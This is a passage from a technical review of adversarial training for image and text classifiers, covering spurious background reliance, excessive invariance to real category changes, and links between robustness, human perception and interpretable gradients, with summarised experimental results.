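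Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. Under l-infinity attacks, the spurious features became important only after the researchers scaled them up. The damage from an l1 attack depends only on the largest weight, so the best weights become equal at large budgets. With four core and six spurious features, the spurious share would approach 60%. When the researchers then disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, predictors trained on all the features deteriorated more than predictors trained only on the core ones.

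The theory assumes that the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, like a bird and its background. It does not cover cues that also alter the object, such as the colour of the whole picture. It also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, not what a network learns from a finite dataset. Whether deep image classifiers behave similarly has to be tested experimentally.

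### Background reliance in adversarially trained image networks

For their image tests, Moayeri and colleagues used 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Ten were ResNet18s and ten were ResNet50s, and each set covered five l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baselines were an ordinarily trained ResNet18 and ResNet50.

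One comparison tested networks on two sets of difficult pictures. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects the object and the background alike. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the difficult pictures by its accuracy on the ordinary ones. This ratio was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. This fits the theory, since only ObjectNet breaks the usual correlations, but it is weak evidence about backgrounds in particular because the viewpoints changed as well.

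ImageNet-9 allows a cleaner test. Its makers sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. One version uses backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and the other uses backgrounds from random pictures. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures the effect of breaking the correlation between background and class. The gap was larger than the baseline's in nine of the ten networks trained against l2 perturbations, but in only five of the ten trained against l-infinity perturbations. For the ResNet50 trained with the largest l2 budget, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

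On Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They compared accuracy on birds with the usual background and birds with the opposite one. The accuracy gap between these two groups was larger than the baseline's for all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks. On both datasets, the gaps mostly grew with the training budget. The new layer was trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so the Waterbirds result reflects both the features and that layer.

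Another kind of test adds noise to one region of a picture at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had introduced it earlier that year with RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with the outline of each object marked. They measured the accuracy A with noise on the background and the accuracy B with noise on the object, and computed:

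relative foreground sensitivity = (A − B) / (2 × the smaller of M and 1 − M), where M = (A + B)/2

If a network gets 80% right with a noisy background and 60% right with a noisy object, its average accuracy, M, is 0.7. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by 0.6, the largest gap possible at that average, gives 0.33. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes it easier to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees.

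Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of the network types tested, far below ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. Heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each network differed little between types, so someone inspecting them could easily miss the effect.

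The later tests on the 20 networks found the same pattern on RIVAL10 for both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all thousand classes, sensitivity to core regions fell with l2 training but not with l-infinity training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the spurious features there have a smaller scale. With a thousand classes, a small change may be enough to turn the background typical of one class into that of another. This explanation is consistent with their theory, but they did not measure the features' scale.

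They repeated the tests on other network designs. A wider ResNet50 with an l2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its baseline. Five other designs, each with an l2 budget of 3, also supported the main findings. Some wide networks trained against l-infinity attacks had smaller gaps than the baseline. The researchers note that their theory allows networks trained this way to ignore a spurious feature, but does not explain why they would rely on it less than ordinarily trained networks do.

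### Spurious cues that protect against attacks

If robust features can be spurious, adding a strong spurious cue to the data should make a classifier harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained ResNet18. They gave most pictures in the first five classes a red tint and most in the other five a green tint by raising one colour channel by a quarter of its full range. In the strongest version, 95% of the pictures had their class's tint. The test pictures were tinted in the same proportions.

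Networks trained with the stronger correlation were more accurate on unaltered pictures, and under attack their advantage was up to four times as large. The tint narrows the choice to five classes but cannot identify which one is correct. For example, cats are in the red half and dogs in the green half, so an attack that makes a cat resemble a dog also has to overcome the tint. The tint is eight times as large as a typical l-infinity budget of 8/255. Brightness worked as well as colour.

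The tint is artificial, but Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect with real backgrounds. They continued training their networks on one of the two versions of ImageNet-9 and attacked them on test pictures from the same version. Networks were more accurate when backgrounds matched the class, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack. Some of the robust accuracy on a standard test can therefore come from the background.

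*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a related pattern in four ordinarily trained networks. The study splits each picture into spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradients to fine detail, and searches for a small set that is enough for a network to recognise a class. These sets contain only about 5% of the frequencies and mostly correspond to textures. In the most extreme case, a ResNet18 recognised 66% of complete pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures were reduced to the selected frequencies.

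Under an l-infinity attack at 4/255, the networks recognised classes with such shortcuts more often than other classes. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which have different textures, they did worse on the shortcut classes. The attack was a simple, single-step one, and the shortcut classes were also easier without an attack, which may account for part of the difference. A texture can also belong to the concept, as a window screen's mesh arguably does, so some of these shortcuts may not be spurious.

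### Lower accuracy as an alternative explanation

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which might be enough to explain why they struggle with unusual backgrounds. In the 2022 tests, the ordinary ResNet50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56.1% and 54.5% for the versions trained with the largest l2 and l-infinity perturbation budgets. Neither the absolute nor the relative background gap corrects for this difference. A less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, which makes the absolute gap smaller, while dividing by a lower accuracy makes the relative gap larger.

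RIVAL10 provides a better control because every network in the original study exceeded 90% accuracy on it after the researchers fitted a new last layer for the ten classes. The adversarially trained ResNets were still unusually sensitive to backgrounds.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, controlled for accuracy in another way. They ranked the pictures in each of 357 ImageNet classes by how strongly spurious cues appeared in them, such as water with otters. Then they tested 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures per class. Every network did worse on the lowest-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy on the two groups was closely related across networks, but adversarially trained networks did worse on the lowest-ranked pictures than this trend predicted.

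However, the variance of the gap was about three times as large between classes as between networks, and very different kinds of networks had large gaps on the same classes. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter much more than the training method. Adversarial training apparently strengthens shortcuts that networks already learn from the same pictures in ordinary training.

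These studies share several authors, so results from a separate group are useful. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced Spurious ImageNet, a dataset covering 100 classes. For each class, it has 75 pictures that show a spurious cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. The score measures how often a network gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random picture of a hummingbird than for a random picture of a feeder alone. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

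An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.851, while two adversarially trained ones scored 0.630 and 0.651. The first robust network scored far below 0.5 on some classes. Its score on flagpoles was 0.279, which means it usually assigned higher confidence to the label "flagpole" for a picture of a flag without a pole than for a test picture of a flagpole.

This is a large difference, but the networks again differed in accuracy too. The robust networks classified 57% to 58% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary ResNet50. More accurate networks tended to score better on Spurious ImageNet overall, and no ordinary network in the comparison had an accuracy below 79%. The researchers had also used the first robust network to find the cues and help choose the pictures, which could have biased the result. The second robust network was not used in the selection and scored nearly the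 same, so selection is a less likely explanation. Still, other robust networks may rely on the same cues as the one used to find them.

Taken together, the image tests make it likely that l2 adversarial training increases ResNets' reliance on backgrounds by more than lower accuracy alone would. The evidence is mixed for l-infinity training, which is more common in robustness benchmarks.

### Conditions that weaken or reverse the effect

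Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, extended the theory from predicting numbers to classification and found cases in which perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature. In their model, each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, one around +μ and one around −μ. The core feature is always in the cluster that matches the label, while the spurious feature is in the matching cluster only in a given share of cases. A feature is more separable if its clusters overlap less.

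They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The outcome depended on the norm, the strength of the correlation and the separability of the features:

| Training data | l2 perturbations | l-infinity perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong spurious correlation, spurious feature more separable | Can reduce accuracy after the shift | Can reduce accuracy after the shift |
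| Strong spurious correlation, core feature more separable | No consistent gain | Can increase accuracy after the shift |
| Moderate spurious correlation | No consistent gain | Can increase accuracy after the shift, over a wide range of separability |

The form of the attack helps explain the second row. An l-infinity attack moves the clusters of both features towards the wrong class by the same amount. This removes a larger share of the signal from the less separable feature, here the spurious one. An l2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it does the most damage to the feature the classifier relies on most.

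The results held when the researchers perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But the experiments used synthetic data with two features, and the theoretical predictions assumed a perturbation budget of only 0.01. Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. Their model could account for the mixed l-infinity results on images, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether adversarial training will increase or reduce a particular network's reliance on irrelevant features.

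Theories more favourable to adversarial training often address a different question. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for a certain kind of structured data, ordinary training mainly learns non-robust features and adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. This is consistent with the results above if some of the robust features are backgrounds.

Robust networks also have features that are useful on other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reused these features for 12 new classification tasks, and the robust networks matched or outperformed ordinary ones despite being less accurate on ImageNet. So adversarial training does not simply replace information about objects with information about backgrounds. A network may represent both but give the background too much influence on the final decision.

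The effects of adversarial training also depend on its purpose. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) adapted it for vision transformers, a newer network design than ResNets, to improve accuracy rather than to resist a determined attacker. Accuracy improved both on ordinary pictures and on five datasets with distribution shifts. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks and found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and robustness to natural shifts among networks of the same design. Pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural shifts.

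### Reducing reliance on spurious features

If a robust network already represents the object, changing how its last layer uses features may be enough to reduce its reliance on irrelevant ones. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layers of five networks, one of them adversarially trained, on the 100 pictures per class with the weakest spurious cues. This reduced the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the cues to below 5 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen pictures did not close the gap.

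*Spurious Features Everywhere* avoids retraining. Its method, SpuFix, finds the part of a class's score that comes from a known spurious cue and removes it whenever it would raise the score. On the first robust ResNet50, this increased the Spurious ImageNet score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The score for flagpoles rose from 0.279 to 0.819. The researchers also tested SpuFix on 30 pictures they had collected without using any network's output, and the number of pictures of flags, buildings and bird feeders that the network mistook for the associated class fell from 21 to 7. Even after the correction, the robust network scored below the uncorrected ordinary ResNet50. Both methods require people to identify the spurious cues, and the researchers judged them by background reliance and ordinary accuracy, not by accuracy under attack.

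Another option is to change the perturbations used in training. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses images altered realistically so that a classifier assigns them to another class. Training on these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% over ordinary training, while networks trained on other kinds of perturbation still focused mainly on the background. A realistic change from one kind of bird to another presumably has to alter the bird, whereas a norm-bounded attack can change any pixels.

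*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains networks for robustness to changes in the parts of an image that people have marked as spurious. One of its training methods certifies a limit on how much changes to those parts can affect the network. On DecoyDERM, a set of skin images with a planted cue, the average effect of perturbing the spurious part fell from 6,742 with ordinary training to 1.3 with certified training. The effect of perturbing the core part fell less, from 7,919 to 454, so the network became far more sensitive to the core than to the cue.

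The method worked better on some datasets than on others. On a plant-image dataset, the effects of perturbing the spurious and core parts fell to similar levels, 89 and 98. The network became more stable overall, but the relative importance of the two parts changed little. On the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, certified training more than doubled the effect of perturbing the spurious part, from 0.42 to 0.90.

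## How robustness can make a classifier ignore a real change of category

A norm-bounded attack can change any part of a picture, including the object. If it changes the object enough, the picture belongs to a new category and the classifier should change its answer. Adversarial training penalises the classifier for doing so, because the loss compares its answer with the original picture's label. The classifier therefore learns to make mistakes on these pictures. The standard method depends on every allowed change preserving the label, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a subtle assumption.

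### Two opposite errors

Suppose a detector of sentences that describe an injury correctly ignores "nobody was hurt". If it flags the sentence after a typing error turns "hurt" into "hrt", it is too sensitive. If it still ignores the sentence after "nobody" becomes "somebody", it is too invariant. As before, c(x) is the label that careful human judges would give. For an input x that the classifier f gets right and an allowed change d, the two errors are:

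- Excessive sensitivity: f(x + d) ≠ f(x), although c(x + d) = c(x).
- Excessive invariance: f(x + d) = f(x), although c(x + d) ≠ c(x).

Robust accuracy penalises only excessive sensitivity. An excessively invariant answer counts as correct, since it still matches the original label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a test for one error can miss the other completely. In their example, a classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on the inner or outer of two spheres with the same centre. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on ordinary test points is still nearly 100%.

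An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates, so the classifier's answer cannot change even though the category does. Starting from the outer sphere, the attacker can change the answer without leaving that sphere by shrinking the other 490 coordinates and enlarging the ignored ones. The first attack works only from the inner sphere and the second only from the outer, so someone who tested only for excessive sensitivity, which the second attack exploits, would find no fault with how the classifier treats the inner sphere.

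### Why a fixed budget forces mistakes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a follow-up by the same five researchers, put the argument in geometric terms. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves x into another category:

ε*(x) = min ‖d‖ such that c(x + d) ≠ c(x)

The inputs within the perturbation budget ε form a ball around x. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the true boundary between the categories cuts through the ball, so some of the inputs inside belong to the other category. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must get those inputs wrong. Better training cannot prevent these errors, because the robustness requirement causes them.

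A smaller budget avoids the forced mistake but leaves the classifier unprotected against larger changes that do not affect the category. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any l2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. The right budget also varies from picture to picture, because some pairs of categories are easier to turn into each other than others.

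### Handwritten digits that change category

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, with values from 0 to 1. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers resisted large perturbations. To change a digit's category by altering as few pixels as possible, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took a test digit, such as an 8, and compared it with training digits of other classes, which they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized slightly to match it.
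2. They picked the closest match, such as a 3, and divided the pixels that differed into clusters.
3. They applied different combinations of these clusters to the 8 and used an image-generating network to choose the most convincing result.

The successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average. For l-infinity limits of 0.3 and 0.4, the researchers instead blended each digit with one from another class as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

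Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The label changed for 55% of the images with few altered pixels. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, it changed for 21% of the automatically made images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Tramèr and colleagues describe a change as successful when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit. At that threshold, however, the 2019 paper gives only 48% for the few-pixel images and 14% for the automatically made ones at 0.3. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common label changed.

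The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with the new human label on the automatically made images that had changed category:

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, which turns every pixel black or white first | 47% | 0% | 8% |

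Binary-ABS shows how the error can arise. If a classifier turns every pixel below 0.5 black, an attacker can add a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 that makes a 1 look like a 4 to people, and the classifier will still label the image a 1.

The percentages for the 0.3 budget come from only about 21 images, and the comparison depends on which ordinary network is used. The ordinary network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images and none of the l-infinity ones. Three of the five robust classifiers still did worse than that network on the few-pixel images, but none did worse on the l-infinity ones. Comparing networks of a single design provides better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of such networks, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even training with a low budget of around 0.1 made a network more excessively invariant than ordinary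 training did. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues also kept the design fixed in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), and accuracy on the handmade images fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training.

Certification does not prevent this failure. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set were correct and would stay the same under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically made images with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. Both agreement rates exactly match the share of images whose human label had not changed. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label, which was no longer right for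 many of these images.

### Why the mistakes do not show up in ordinary tests

A classifier can be this invariant and still score well on the MNIST test set because few of its digits lie between categories. The digits are centred and cleaned up, and some crude properties predict their labels well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and still does after perturbations of 0.4, although it is presumably of little help with handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues call such properties overly robust features. In the terms used here, they are robust, useful and spurious.

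The earlier example with an object cue of 0.1y and a background cue works the same way. At a budget of 0.2, the attacker can change an object cue of 0.1 to −0.1, its value in the other category. If the object alone defines the category, this is a real change of category, and the classifier that uses only the background ignores it. Its robust accuracy of 95% therefore counts some wrong answers as correct.

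### Small budgets on photographs

The budgets in the MNIST experiments are large. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 (about 0.031) that is usual for CIFAR-10, and it may be that no change of 8/255 alters what a photograph shows. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues provided evidence for this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the l-infinity distance between the closest pictures with different labels in four datasets. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy pictures, the distance was at least three times the usual budget, and in CIFAR-10 it was 0.212. They also proved that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust if the categories are this far apart.

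But existing pictures from different categories can be much farther apart than a picture is from the true boundary. In MNIST, the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart. By the reasoning of Yang and colleagues, a classifier could safely keep its answer within about half that distance (0.368) of every digit. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3, people gave about a fifth of the resulting images a different label from the original.

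Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for changes of category at the standard CIFAR-10 budget. They attacked a network with 73.7% robust accuracy, and three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. Most of the 727 were ambiguous, but in 39% of them, about 280 pictures or 2.8% of the test set, the network and most of the people gave the same new label. The benchmark counted the network's answers to these pictures as errors, although the change of label was justified. A network with 100% robust accuracy would have to give these pictures their original labels, even though most of the people no longer did.

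All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the pictures probably weren't simply hard to begin with. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. *VanillaBench* still used the same budget in 2026.

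For ImageNet, the evidence comes from larger changes to the images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter animal pictures and showed each result to people for a fifth of a second. At an l2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. That budget is ten times the one used to train the network that produced the pictures, so the result does not show that training at the usual budget forces mistakes.

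At the usual budgets, forced mistakes seem to affect a few per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and perhaps very few in ImageNet. Training may still make a classifier too invariant outside the budget, as it did on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test this on photographs.

Ordinary training does not prevent excessive invariance either. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, changed a picture of a goose step by step into a picture of a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would have affected the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. With both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet50, the resulting pictures looked almost exactly like the target, but the network still gave them the original label with high confidence. Such a picture also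 shows excessive sensitivity, since a small change to the terrier picture makes the network answer "goose".

### Better measures of distance

An ideal distance measure would put every picture of a category closer to the others in that category than to any picture outside it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure, a classifier could store one example of each category and label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Looking for a perfect measure is therefore no shortcut to learning the concept, although an imperfect one may still be better than a norm.

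Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried this on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%. The researchers blame conflicting demands, such as having to answer "frog" for a frog that the attack has made look partly like a deer. Their own method treats two kinds of large change differently:

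- For changes that probably preserve the category, the network learns to keep its answer. The attack makes these by limiting a perceptual distance, which compares how a network responds to the two pictures.
- For changes that may alter the category, the network learns an answer between the one it gives for the original and the one it gives for a more strongly altered version.

The method outperformed earlier ones at both budgets. But the perceptual distance separated the two kinds of change when the researchers computed it with an adversarially trained network, not with an ordinary one. The measure was useful because the adversarially trained network already responded to pictures somewhat as people do.

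One can also train on pictures whose category has changed. Rauter and colleagues added 500 such digits, labeled by ten people, to adversarial training. The network got 71% of the handmade images right, compared with 57.9% without the extra digits, but its accuracy under ordinary attacks fell from 88.9% to 79%. The human labels were essential, because when the researchers retrained an ordinary network with the image-making program's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits dropped to 7.9%.

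### One word that reverses the meaning

Texts with opposite meanings can be close together in embedding distance as well as edit distance. Language classifiers usually turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and some robustness methods require the same answer for all embeddings within a distance ε of the original. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, point out that words used in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, even opposites such as "good" and "bad". "Nobody" and "somebody" also occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be close. If they are within ε of each other, a classifier that is robust around "nobody was hurt" must give "somebody was hurt" the same label.

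La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness as an alternative to robustness to word substitution, which only measures whether a classifier keeps its answer. To test semantic robustness, one chooses a linguistic rule, such as negation, rewrites texts according to it, and checks whether the classifier labels the results about as accurately as ordinary texts. The rewriting may change the correct label. For example, the classifier should give opposite answers for "The movie was good" and "The movie was not good."

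They took small networks trained on film reviews and tested them on negations such as "It is false that this thriller is good". The ordinary networks were about 90% accurate on normal reviews but did worse than guessing on the negations. Training for robustness in the embedding space made little difference to one network design, whose accuracy went from 40% to 39% or 42%, depending on ε. The other design improved from 38% to 50% or 47%. On sentences with mixed sentiment, such as praise for an actor in a bad film, robust training lowered the first design's accuracy from 47% to 29% or 28%, but there was no such fall on a second test set.

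Robustness to small changes in the embeddings did not produce an understanding of negation or consistently harm it. The ε values, 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, were probably too small for a change to reach a word's opposite. BERT, a larger language model with extensive pre-training, scored 79% on the negations without robustness training.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for a trade-off between fickleness and obstinacy. They call a classifier fickle if it changes its answer when a word is replaced with a synonym, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when a word is replaced with its opposite. The two tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example of obstinacy, BERT was more than 99% confident that a statement about employers followed from another sentence,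 and it remained so when "employers" was changed to "employee".

The researchers compared four ways of training BERT. A2T is adversarial training with synonyms, and SAFER replaces words with random synonyms during training and can certify the result. The balanced method, which is the researchers' own, moves the network's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its opposite version. The figures show how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better:

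| Training | Inference, synonyms | Inference, opposites | Same question, synonyms | Same question, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much less fickle but more obstinate. It had a larger effect on the inference task with RoBERTa, a similar model, raising the success rate of opposites from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T reduced fickleness without making BERT more obstinate and made RoBERTa only slightly more so, which shows that the trade-off depends on the method. The balanced method made both models much less obstinate but left them far more fickle than SAFER did.

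SAFER's synonym lists may explain part of its effect. Chen and colleagues built them from words with similar embeddings, and such words can be opposites. SAFER may therefore have trained the models on some sentences whose meaning had changed but whose label had not. The program that inserted opposites could also make mistakes, since replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the correct answer. When the researchers added or removed "not" instead, they found the trade-off on the question task but no significant one on the inference task.

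They also tried to measure the trade-off in detectors of toxic comments by adding toxic words to harmless comments. The attack succeeded almost every time, meaning that the detectors still labelled the comments harmless. Because the available detectors already failed this often, they could not study whether robustness training made the problem worse.

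## What robust image classifiers share with human perception

There is good evidence that adversarial training brings image classifiers closer to human perception, although it can also make them miss a real change of category. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the basic argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. People normally give the same answer when every pixel of a picture changes slightly, and adversarial training gives this invariance to networks that lack it. The network can then no longer depend on patterns too faint for people to notice, so it has to use the remaining patterns, which may be the ones people use.

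The definitions do not guarantee this last step, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Why a robust network gives up fine detail

Tsipras and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate what adversarial training removes. One strong feature, like the background cue in the earlier example, equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number. A single weak feature hardly predicts the label, but their average has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time.

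An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns each ηy into −ηy. This makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes. No classifier can avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

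Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may outperform people on some benchmarks by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, robust networks could be less accurate partly because they have become more like people. But in the paper's theoretical model, the strong feature that a robust classifier relies on doesn't have to be part of the concept.

### Gradients that people can read

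The gradient of the loss measures how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, and it can be displayed as a map of the image. Tsipras and colleagues compared these maps for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to broad animal classes. The ordinary networks' maps looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers did not process the maps beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extreme ones.

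They also made perturbations much larger than those used in training. For the ImageNet pictures, they raised the loss as far as they could within an l2 distance of 40, rather than 1. The result looked like a noisy version of the original picture when they used an ordinary network, but often looked like an animal of another class when they used a robust one. The researchers judged these pictures by eye and called their work on gradients exploratory.

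### What a readable gradient proves

A readable gradient is not proof that a network uses the highlighted pixels, nor is an ordinary network's noisy gradient proof that it uses something else. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested these inferences with BlockMNIST, a dataset built so that the relevant region is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch with lines through it, which is unrelated to the class.

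The ordinary networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the patch left almost all their predictions unchanged, so they were using only the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch. The adversarially trained networks were just as accurate and did not use the patch either, but their gradients highlighted only the digit. Because both kinds of network used the same region, a clearer gradient after adversarial training is not, by itself, evidence that the network has started using better features.

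Shah and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' gradients to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in an extremely wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task. It is still unclear how adversarial training reduces leakage.

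In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. Shah and colleagues therefore ranked each picture's pixels by the size of their gradients and trained a new network on pictures that kept only the highest-ranked ones. They did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels and compared the two accuracies. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever they kept less than 40% of the picture. For adversarially trained ResNets, the highest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy, and a larger perturbation budget during training widened the gap.

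A robust network's gradients are a better guide to which pixels are informative, but a gradient that highlighted the lakes in Waterbirds would also pass this test. BlockMNIST doesn't address this problem because the patch cannot serve as a shortcut.

### Why robustness and interpretability go together

Conversely, training a network to have clearer heatmaps tends to make it harder to attack. One explanation is that fragile features are mostly the same ones that people cannot interpret, so removing one kind removes the other. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this, because its network learned something useful from perturbations that meant nothing to people.

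Robustness and interpretability may also both be side effects of regularisation, but that explains little without specifying which constraint produces both. Superposition could be another link, since overlapping features are hard to interpret and easy to attack. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks became more vulnerable as they represented more features per dimension. This is only a correlation, and a network with more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to exploit.

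The paper's measure of features per dimension also depends on the size of the weights. This is a problem when applying the measure to classifiers, because one can often increase the size of a classifier's weights without changing any of its answers. The toy networks don't have this problem because they use the same weights to compress and reconstruct their inputs, so the size of the weights affects the output.

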